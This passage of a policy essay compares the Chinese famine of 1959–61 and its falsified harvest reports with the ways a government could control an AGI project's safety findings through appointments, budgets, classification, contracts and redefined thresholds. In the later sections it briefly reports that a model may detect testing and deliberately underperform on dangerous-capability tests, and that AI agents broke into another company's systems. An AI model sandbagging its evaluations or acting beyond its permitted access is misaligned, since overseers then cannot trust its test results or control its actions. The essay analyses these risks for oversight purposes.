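Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, with the lowest figure from the demographer Ansley Coale and the highest from the historian Frank Dikötter. Judith Banister estimates 30 million, and Brown, in *China's Great Leap Forward*, uses about the same number, roughly one Chinese person in twenty.

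These are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, so they depend on the death rate assumed to be normal. In a population of 650 million, raising that rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by about 2 million deaths over three years. The estimates also differ because demographers disagree about how many deaths the authorities never registered. Families in a starving village had little reason to report them.

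Fan and colleagues use a low estimate, based on official death rates, of 4.1 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. The timing matters more here than the totals, because most of the deaths came in 1960, the second year of the famine, after the government had had time to react.

### Whether Beijing knew

In those two years China exported 6.9 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed 34 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Fan and colleagues investigated whether the central government did this in ignorance. They could not observe what officials knew, so they studied two decisions. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send to other regions, and from 1958 provincial leaders decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages.

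One study used provincial data for 1954 to 1966 to test, for each year, whether the provinces that suffered most also got the most help. It measured suffering in four ways: the fall in the harvest, the excess death rate, the number of survivors born in each year, and the deaths of small children recorded in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. By 1959 at the latest, provincial leaders were selling more grain back to the countryside in the worst-hit provinces. Beijing did not reduce its demands on those provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it took more from provinces whose harvests had fallen further.

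This is good evidence that provincial leaders knew about the hunger, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because leaders who knew and did not care would have behaved the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that the government had helped provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956. In 1954 it cut Hubei's deliveries from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in another 450,000. They also point to the reduction in sown area, which even a callous government would have had little reason to make if it expected a shortage.

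Frank Dikötter, by contrast, writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports about the countryside, knew of the horror and demanded still more grain. He quotes the minutes of a March 1959 meeting in Shanghai, at which Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians, including Anthony Garnaut, read the remark as a metaphor for cancelling half of the country's industrial projects so that the rest could get enough materials.

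Fan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told the officials to find their own solutions, and some months later they falsely replied that they had. The leaders' ignorance therefore explains their decisions of late 1958 fairly well. By 1960 they had received enough warnings to justify sending someone to check, and their failure to do so was partly a choice. When Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent time in his home province in 1961, he soon found out how false the harvest figures were.

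### Quotas that did not follow the harvest

Meng and colleagues calculate that the grain left in the countryside from the 1959 harvest came to 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that preventing mass death required 804 calories, and that heavy work and healthy child development required 1,871. Even if seed, feed and husks took a quarter of the grain, about 1,750 calories remained. If villages had shared this evenly, few people would have starved.

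Death rates during the famine varied widely and, unexpectedly, were higher where farms produced more food per person. This pattern held across 19 provinces with about 77 per cent of the population, but not in other years. Researchers also found it in 511 counties by counting survivors in the 1990 census, which was not affected by the motives officials had for falsifying figures in 1960.

They argue that the state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions. They illustrate this with two farming regions that each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A usually grows 250 tonnes and owes the state 106, and region B usually grows 170 and owes 29. In a bad year both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tonnes. The quotas stay the same, so A keeps 94 tonnes and B keeps 107. Together the regions keep 201 tonnes, enough to meet their combined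 need of 200, but people in A, the more productive region, go hungry because it is 6 tonnes short.

To estimate how many deaths inflexible quotas caused, Meng and colleagues predicted each province's target from its output two years earlier and its recent growth. They compared the difference between target and harvest with the death rate from 1954 to 1964. Where the two were equal, their model predicts a death rate of about 10.3 per thousand, close to the average just before the famine. By this method, the quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths, depending on which other influences the model includes.

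Fan and colleagues object that the system was flexible when Beijing had good information. They find that provinces with smaller harvests delivered less grain in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Meng and colleagues answer that relief in 1954 was not proportional to losses. One of their own results suggests that both groups are partly right, because quotas already adjusted poorly in normal years and adjusted worse during the Leap. For every kilogram by which a harvest missed its target, the countryside kept about half a kilogram less in normal years and 0.7 kilograms less in the famine.

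Meng and colleagues built their targets from output figures designed to avoid the exaggerations of the time, so the estimate of 32 to 43 per cent does not directly measure the effect of the sputniks. They regard false reporting as an additional cause, because an inflated report raises the next target.

### The careers of provincial leaders

In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) tried to measure the effect of ambition by comparing provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had much to gain from promotion. Alternate members collected about 3 per cent more excess grain, which Kung and Chen linked to 1.11 more deaths per thousand people, or about 33,000 deaths in a province of 30 million. They concluded that rank could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

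These numbers are too doubtful to rely on. The American Political Science Review's editors warned in a 2023 *Expression of Concern* that the article they come from may contain errors serious enough to make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades. These leaders should differ little except in status, so a jump in procurement at the line would suggest that status caused it. He found a difference there three times as large as the average difference between the grades. But few provincial leaders can have been close to the line, and Kung had also co-written the original study. It is well documented from individual cases that officials exaggerated to protect or advance their careers, but the number of deaths their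 ambition caused is unknown.

### Procurement, false reports and bad farming

Nobody has calculated how many deaths close planting and deep ploughing caused, but the harvest figures allow a rough limit for 1959. Output fell by about 30 million tonnes. At the 1958 yield, the 12 million hectares that farms stopped sowing would have produced about 19 million of them. The remaining 11 million came from a drop in yield of about 6 per cent on the land they did sow. Even if the new methods caused that entire drop, they were responsible for little more than a third of the lost grain. Bad weather, missing workers and the weak incentives of the communes all lowered yields too, so the real share was probably much smaller. (The methods may already have reduced the 1958 yield, which would make this limit too low.)

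The economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed 33 per cent of the collapse in grain output between 1958 and 1961 to the diversion of labour and other resources away from farming. They attributed another 28 per cent to excessive procurement, which took so much food that farm workers were too hungry to work properly and the next crop shrank.

False reports have no separate percentage because they acted through many other causes. They raised the quotas, encouraged the government to sow less land and export more grain, and delayed relief. Adding up the percentages from different studies would also be a mistake. In the invented village, the false report and the poor harvest together caused a loss 4.5 tonnes greater than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no way to calculate how much of that extra loss was due to each.

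On this evidence, Lysenko bears a small share of the blame for the famine. His denial of competition was only one reason for close planting, which was itself only one reason for lower yields. The events of 1961 also suggest that yields mattered less than what the state did with the grain. By Fan and colleagues' figures, the countryside kept less grain per person that year than in any other year of the Leap, yet the number of excess deaths fell by almost four-fifths. The government had by then admitted that there was a famine, and it cut procurement, sent workers back to the villages and raised grain imports from 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million.

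## How a government could dictate an AGI project's safety conclusions

China's leaders learned about the harvests of 1958 and 1959 from officials whose careers depended on good news. If a government built the most advanced AI systems itself, the people testing them for danger could be in a similar position. The government would pay them, choose their managers and decide who read their reports, and it would badly want the project to succeed.

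Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A state-run AGI project is one that a government owns, or directs closely enough to appoint its leaders and control its reports. Its safety conclusions would be official findings on whether a system is safe to train further, use or release. In late 2026 private companies still build the leading American systems, so there is no American project of this kind to study. But the US government already tests private companies' models and has used several of the powers a government would need to control such findings.

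### Ownership, contracts and compulsion

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under army control. The commission wanted the government to fund private companies through multiyear contracts, so its plan did not require the government to own the laboratories.

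In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a more extreme version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and she takes no position on whether it would be a good idea. She is concerned that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AGI to private companies would.

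Hastings-Woodhouse also explains how the government might get control without buying anything. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Training an advanced AI system takes huge numbers of specialised chips. If the president reserved most of them for one project, other companies could not train comparable systems, even though no law would forbid it. She notes that people dispute whether the president could use the Act this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

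These arrangements would protect safety testers to different degrees. A company with an ordinary contract can refuse a government demand and give up the money. A company under a compulsory order cannot withdraw, but its testers still work for it rather than the government. If the government owns the project, it also employs the testers, and a tester who refuses to change a report may find no other employer in the field.

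### Findings a sponsor might not want

A political sponsor would have most reason to resist three kinds of finding. The first is that a model has crossed a danger threshold, for example by giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. In the project Hastings-Woodhouse describes, technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Each report could lead to tighter security and a delayed release.

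The second is that training should pause. A pause conflicts with the purpose of a project set up to win a race. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took charge of the administration's AI policy in October 2026 and said that "the risk of not being first is high". According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), he added that being first would help the country deal with the risks, particularly those from its adversaries. His argument has some merit, since a country that falls behind has little say over what the leading country builds. But an official who believes it will want very strong evidence before agreeing to a pause, and evidence of a danger that has not yet happened is rarely that strong.

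The third concerns the cause of an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers during a test. Investigators might blame the way the developers trained the model, a weak barrier around the test, or an employee who set the test up wrongly. If training is to blame, other models trained the same way may do it again, and the project may have to retrain them all, whereas if the employee is blamed, one person loses a job. Lysenko's defenders similarly blamed careless farm workers when chilled seed germinated badly.

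### Appointments and budgets

The main American body that tests AI models is a small division of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Early in Donald Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The first renaming removed the word "safety", but the centre continued to test models before release and to look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The renaming is therefore weak evidence that its findings changed.

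Its leadership changes are more worrying. In April 2026 a former researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, became director. Days later the White House asked him to resign. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, some officials felt the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has had no permanent director since, and that the head of its parent institute is standing in.

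The first director's removal does not look like punishment for a finding, since he had hardly had time to produce one that anyone could object to. But anyone who takes the job now knows that the White House can remove a director within a week. In the Soviet Union, power over appointments gave Lysenko control of the institutes that might have tested his claims.

In October 2026 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI.) Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of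 AI and recommend how the government should respond. Its report is therefore due in early February 2027.

Trump told the group to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, so the officials who will report on AI's risks are also responsible for keeping the country ahead. Many ministries both promote and supervise an industry, and such a group can still write an honest report. The report would be easier to trust if someone outside the group could check the evidence.

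The testing centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Testers who can afford fewer experiments will miss more dangers, even if the findings they do report are correct. A sponsor who wanted fewer warnings could therefore cut the budget without ever having to discuss a particular result.

There is no evidence that the administration kept the budget low for this purpose. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. Some people also hope that closer ties with the White House will bring the centre more money, though those ties would give the White House more influence over its work.

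### Classified tests and unpublished reports

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). According to the Hindustan Times, White House officials had told the department's testing centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI.

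Trump signed the order on 2 June. Soon afterwards, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and by November they had not resumed.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing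 AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the end of October, the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

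The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. Developers can also train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well without being any safer. But these are mainly reasons to hide the test questions and the most dangerous answers. The government could still say which models it had tested and whether they had passed.

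Classification matters to a sponsor because it limits who can notice a change. If the test, the results and the pass mark are all secret, only people with security clearances can compare a public verdict with the evidence behind it, and the government decides who gets a clearance. It can also revoke the clearance of a scientist whose advice is unwelcome. The Atomic Energy Commission did this in 1954 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, and so ended his role as a government adviser. The charges against him included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. That opposition was partly a technical judgement and partly a view about policy, so the case is not a pure example of punishing a finding.

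Secrecy can also put one person or agency in a position to hold up a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an AGI project could learn from CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one. According to an account from 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could send it on to the final recipients. This worked well for news of foreign threats, which the agency had good reason to pass on quickly. Whoever controlled the channel might be less willing to pass on a warning about the government's own project.

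### Who tests, and for what

The June executive order told several agencies to develop the classified test, but it left the director of the NSA to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", the category the access framework applies to. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, only has to be consulted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether models meet it, with no outside validation. This slightly overstates the director's power, because the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency also help develop the test. But they all answer to the president, so the objection holds for the government as a whole.

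The order covers only cyberattacks. If a government tests a model for one danger and announces that it passed, many people will assume the model is safe. A sponsor worried about a finding on biological weapons could avoid it by not having the model tested for that risk.

The American government has not done this. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, published 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the testing centre. The questions cover knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried them on about 30 leading models. Models often answered even after recognising that a question could serve a harmful purpose. This result is unwelcome for developers, and it came out while the centre's own reports were still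 on hold. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the centre's parent institute also launched a platform in July for grading models in selected areas.

A sponsor can also change how often testers examine a project's models. As of 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules required new tests each time the effective computing power behind its models doubled. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If a project's computing power grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would produce six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. A government that switched its project from OpenAI's rule to Google DeepMind's would remove four chances to find a problem without falsifying any report.

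The White House took a different approach in the accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not name a common government auditor or a single testing method.

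The accord therefore gives the government little power over findings. It leaves each company close to its own examiner, a serious weakness but a different one from political control. The accord's text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. A law could make the auditors more independent of the companies, or it could let the government choose the auditors.

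The testing centre seems to be developing closer ties to the White House. ABC News, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reports that officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because there may be no written instruction to produce in a dispute.

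### What counts as safe

In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what its title called "woke AI". According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), the order requires federal agencies to buy only language models, the systems behind chatbots, that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Neutrality is harder to test than accuracy because people disagree about which answers are neutral, and under a purchasing rule the buyer decides. The order therefore makes a company's sales to federal agencies depend on a judgement that officials can change, though it does not define which models are dangerous.

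China has put political content into its definition of safety. Its rules for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A chatbot that accurately described how the government handled the famine of 1959–1961 might therefore count as a security problem. China announced these rules openly, and they are not evidence that officials falsify test results. But a pass under such rules is less informative about physical danger, because the result also depends on what the model says about politics.

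Definitions are easiest to change while they are still vague. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model at the fourth level of its safety scale, although it expected to reach that level within two years. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, and it had not settled which scores would trigger a response. If a project leaves the pass mark open until the results are in, its sponsor can choose a mark that the model meets. Lysenko's rule about dominant traits in hybrids also left the criterion open until the results were in.

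Trump's change of vocabulary could have a similar effect, though probably not by design. An order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology did not change with the name. Researchers have used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which many of them consider especially dangerous. If the government uses the word for every current chatbot, officials writing a report can no longer use it to warn that something new has arrived, and would have to find another term and explain it.

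### Contract penalties

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

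In March 2026, after talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. The designation let the Pentagon tell other contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation because the law it was based on concerns the risk that an adversary will tamper with military systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

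On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, which is broader, does not require malicious intent. The dissenting judge thought it does, as the first law does. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon said that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

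The two courts considered the same facts but disagreed about what had provoked the government. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington court held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and was unrelated to its public advocacy on AI safety. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different designations. By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

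Both court cases were about what the Pentagon could do with a working product, not about a safety finding, and a military customer is entitled to buy from someone else. But the dispute shows how much a supplier can lose by refusing the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations.

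In an AGI project run through government contracts, a company would have to weigh this penalty whenever its testers wanted to restrict a model. Refusals would cause particular trouble, because when a model declines a dangerous request, a safety tester may count that as a success while the commander who made the request counts it as a fault. If the commander's department controls the contract, the company has a strong reason to train the refusals away and hope that its testers find the new version acceptable.

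### Setting policy and altering findings

A government is entitled to make many of these decisions. It may choose its officials, set their budgets, keep military secrets and buy the products it prefers. It may also accept a risk that its scientists advise against. Suppose testers report a one-in-five chance that a model is unsafe. If the president releases it anyway, he has made a policy decision that voters can judge. But if he has the testers write "one in fifty", he has altered a finding, and voters no longer know what risk he accepted. The Soviet leadership did something close to this in August 1948, when it declared that the geneticists were wrong.

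As of November 2026, there is no documented case of an American official altering a finding about the safety of an AI model. ABC News describes critics who fear that the testing centre's findings "could be altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry, but the article reports no instance of this.

The evidence for muting is stronger, since officials did tell the centre to stop publishing. But the reported motives do not suggest a plan to hide dangerous models. In the Hindustan Times account, Cairncross and his allies wanted security agencies to have more say over testing, which some of their colleagues resented. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried instead that overzealous testing of any kind would slow companies down. OpenAI wanted the centre to keep its powers. This looks more like a struggle over who does the testing than an agreement about what the results should be.

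The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, and less so than it was in 2025. When the centre published its reports, outside researchers could test the same model and see whether the results agreed. Since June they have had much less to compare, so an altered finding would be harder to detect.

### Reversing three warnings in four

To illustrate how much damage altered findings could do, suppose a project builds 100 models, 20 of them unsafe. Its tests catch 80 per cent of the unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones.

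The testers then issue 24 warnings, 16 of them correct and 8 false alarms. They pass the other 76 models, 4 of which are unsafe. A model judged "safe" therefore has about a 5 per cent chance (4 in 76) of being unsafe, down from 20 per cent before the tests.

If the sponsor then reverses three-quarters of the warnings, without regard to which are correct, 18 warnings become "safe" verdicts, and 12 of those models are dangerous. The project now has 94 models with a "safe" verdict, and 16 of them are dangerous.

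| Case | "Safe" verdicts | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a "safe" model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdicts | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Half the warnings reversed | 88 | 12 | 14% |
| Three-quarters reversed | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| All reversed | 100 | 20 | 20% |

After the reversals, a "safe" verdict is barely more informative than no test. The reversals add more risk if the project uses several models. If it releases ten with "safe" verdicts, and their risks are independent, the reversals raise the chance that at least one is dangerous from about 42 per cent to about 85 per cent.

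An outsider would have trouble noticing the reversals. Two-thirds of the six remaining warnings are correct, the same share as before. The sponsor could present the drop from 24 warnings to 6 as progress. He could also defend a third of his reversals in hindsight, because 6 of the 18 models were safe.

In practice, a sponsor would probably try to save the most capable models rather than choose at random, and those may well be the most dangerous. In the worst case, he uses his 18 reversals on all 16 correct warnings and only 2 false alarms. All 20 unsafe models are then among the 94 with a "safe" verdict and make up 21 per cent of them. People would be slightly better off ignoring the verdicts and choosing a model at random.

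The best argument for letting officials overrule a test is that no test is perfect, and an official with better information than the testers could improve on their work by reversing only the false alarms. But such an official could instead tell the testers what they had missed, and the testers could run the test again.

The same calculation can be applied to a smaller budget. If cuts reduced the share of unsafe models that the tests catch from 80 per cent to 50, with the same rate of false alarms, the testers would pass 82 models, 10 of them unsafe. Even with honest reporting, the chance that a passed model is unsafe would rise from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. This increase is more than half as large as the one caused by reversing three-quarters of the warnings.

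Raising the danger threshold could do as much harm as the reversals. Suppose the government raises it so far that the tests flag only 4 of the 20 unsafe models and 2 of the 80 safe ones. The testers then pass 94 models, 16 of them unsafe, so a model judged "safe" again has a 17 per cent chance of being unsafe. Governments are entitled to set thresholds, so this could be an ordinary policy decision. If the government publishes the old and new thresholds, outside researchers can estimate the extra risk and object to it. If it classifies both, the public can't know that a "safe" verdict now carries three times the risk.

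## Where the comparison with AGI fails, and safeguards for what remains

"Lysenkoism" is a common term of abuse, and critics of American health policy have used it often since Donald Trump chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and longtime opponent of vaccines, as health secretary. The Bulwark's *Before Crackpot RFKism There Was Crackpot Lysenkoism* appeared before Kennedy took office. Science-Based Medicine's *Make America Healthy Again* calls his movement the new Lysenkoism, but acknowledges that the government has not imprisoned or executed anyone.

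David Robert Grimes makes the charge at length in *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker*. His Soviet history is imprecise: he says nuclear scientists removed Lysenko in a coup and blames Lysenko's theories for mass starvation. Crease (2025), in *Can we compare Donald Trump’s health chief to Soviet science boss*, is more careful about the differences between the two countries but wrongly says that Lysenko had lost his influence by 1953.

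In the Soviet case, officials ruled on a question of fact, removed people who disagreed, and left them nowhere to publish. Kennedy has done something like the first two. According to Crease, he ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to revise its website to match his views on the cause of autism, and fired all 17 members of the committee that advises it on vaccines. Grimes adds that Kennedy promised in April 2025 to find the cause of autism by September, a deadline as implausible as Lysenko's for new wheat.

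The third feature is missing. Kennedy wanted a medical journal to retract a vaccine study and threatened to bar federally funded scientists from publishing in several others, but he does not run the journals, and researchers abroad do not depend on him. The label therefore fits his use of appointments, which resembles Lysenko's in the late 1930s, but his case does not resemble that of August 1948. A state-run AGI project should also be compared with the Soviet case part by part, because only some parts would carry over.

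### Courts, newspapers and elections

Soviet courts could not reinstate a dismissed geneticist, newspapers were not free to print his data, and elections could not remove Stalin. The Times Higher Education review of Roll-Hansen's book concludes that it takes "rather special conditions" for the planning of science to become the policing of thought. The United States does not meet those conditions. Judges have blocked some of the health department's funding cuts as illegal, according to Scientific American's *How a year of RFK, Jr., has changed American science*. Crease recounts that in 2019 Trump wrongly said forecasters had predicted Hurricane Dorian would hit Alabama, and ordered the government's weather agency to support him. The claim was easy to expose because anyone could look up the forecasts.

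An elected government can still do great harm by rejecting good evidence. From 1999 Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa doubted that HIV causes AIDS and denied patients antiretroviral drugs. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration against this view. Grimes cites estimates of 343,000 to 354,000 avoidable deaths. But in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps stop mothers from infecting their babies. The court could do so because researchers had published trials of the drug and doctors were free to give evidence.

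In a classified AGI project, judges, reporters and voters would have no equivalent of those published trials. Secrecy would weaken the checks they provide, because somebody has to know that officials changed a finding before anyone can sue over it, report it or vote on it. Some checks would remain, since courts can examine secret evidence and reporters receive leaks. No such project exists, so this is an inference from other fields, but it suggests that democratic checks would protect a safety finding roughly to the extent that outsiders could see it.

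### Fear without terror

One objection to the comparison is that Lysenko's critics in the Soviet Union gave in largely because of terror, which American safety testers don't face. A tester who annoys an official might lose a job or a security clearance, but can usually find other work.

Milder threats do silence some people. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of American government scientists. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 44 per cent of respondents said they could not voice concerns about the agency's work without fear of retaliation, up from 24 per cent in 2015. Some 31 per cent had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase, though nobody had told them to. These figures may be badly skewed, because only 6.67 per cent of the people contacted across all agencies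 replied. Scientists with a grievance may have been keener to answer, and some officials had told staff not to.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. But all three have continued to criticise their former employer in public, which no Soviet geneticist could safely have done after August 1948.

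Mild fear is more likely to suppress a warning when fewer people know about the danger, so a government that cannot terrify its scientists can still make warnings less likely by limiting how many of them know. Suppose ten testers know, and each has a 30 per cent chance of speaking out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. Terror that cut each tester's chance to 2 per cent would reduce this to 18 per cent. Secrecy rules that let only two testers see the result would reduce it to 51 per cent without any terror. Real testers watch one another, so their choices are not independent and the true figures would probably be lower.

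### Failures that nobody sees

AI is more like the Soviet bomb than Soviet wheat in that a false claim about what a system can do would not last long. Officials who ordered a system to write software would soon notice if it could not.

The comparison with the bomb holds less well for the dangers of AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the specific settings of the test. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, yet a model given a million tasks a day will do it about 100 times a day. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and deliberately do badly on a test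 of dangerous abilities.

Some failures are public, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. As an outside firm, Hugging Face could investigate for itself. A failure inside a government data centre might have no such victim, and the people who recorded it would work for the project. A sponsor would therefore get quick, reliable news about a model's abilities, but news about its dangers would be slow, doubtful and much easier to explain away.

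### Companies, and a science without a consensus

Private companies also have reasons to call their models safe. They compete for customers and investors, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it. A single government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about a domestic rival. It is therefore fairer to compare a politically controlled project with several companies, each checking itself, than with an ideal laboratory.

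That is a good argument, but it leaves out the unintended benefits of having several companies. Staff can move between them, and each has an interest in finding faults in the others' models. A regulator can also be independent of all of them. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models, much as the aviation authority inspects aircraft. If the government also built the models, that agency would have to block a project run by its own employer. A state project would also still have foreign rivals, so the pressure to hurry would remain.

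A more awkward difference is that biologists abroad largely agreed about genes in 1948, while there is little agreement today about how hard it is to keep very capable AI systems under control. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. An official who rejects a tester's warning might therefore be right, which weakens any charge of Lysenkoism based only on officials' disagreement with scientists. The lack of agreement also makes real interference harder to detect, because an official can nearly always find a qualified person who shares his view.

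### Integrity rules in American agencies

American agencies have already tried to protect findings from politicians. In surveys from 2005 to 2007, 1,028 government scientists, or 60 per cent of those who answered, said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years, according to *The government sidelines science but to what extent* in Eos. Agencies then adopted scientific integrity policies, mostly from 2011 onwards. Goldman and colleagues count 28 federal bodies with such policies, which may let scientists publish without political approval or do the final review of official statements about their work.

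Their 2018 survey comes closest to testing whether the rules work. At the Interior Department, 76 per cent of respondents agreed that their agency followed its integrity policy, yet 58 per cent said that political interests hindered its science-based decisions. Goldman and colleagues suggest that both answers can be true because the policies mostly govern career staff, while many of the actions that worried scientists were taken by political appointees and fell outside the rules.

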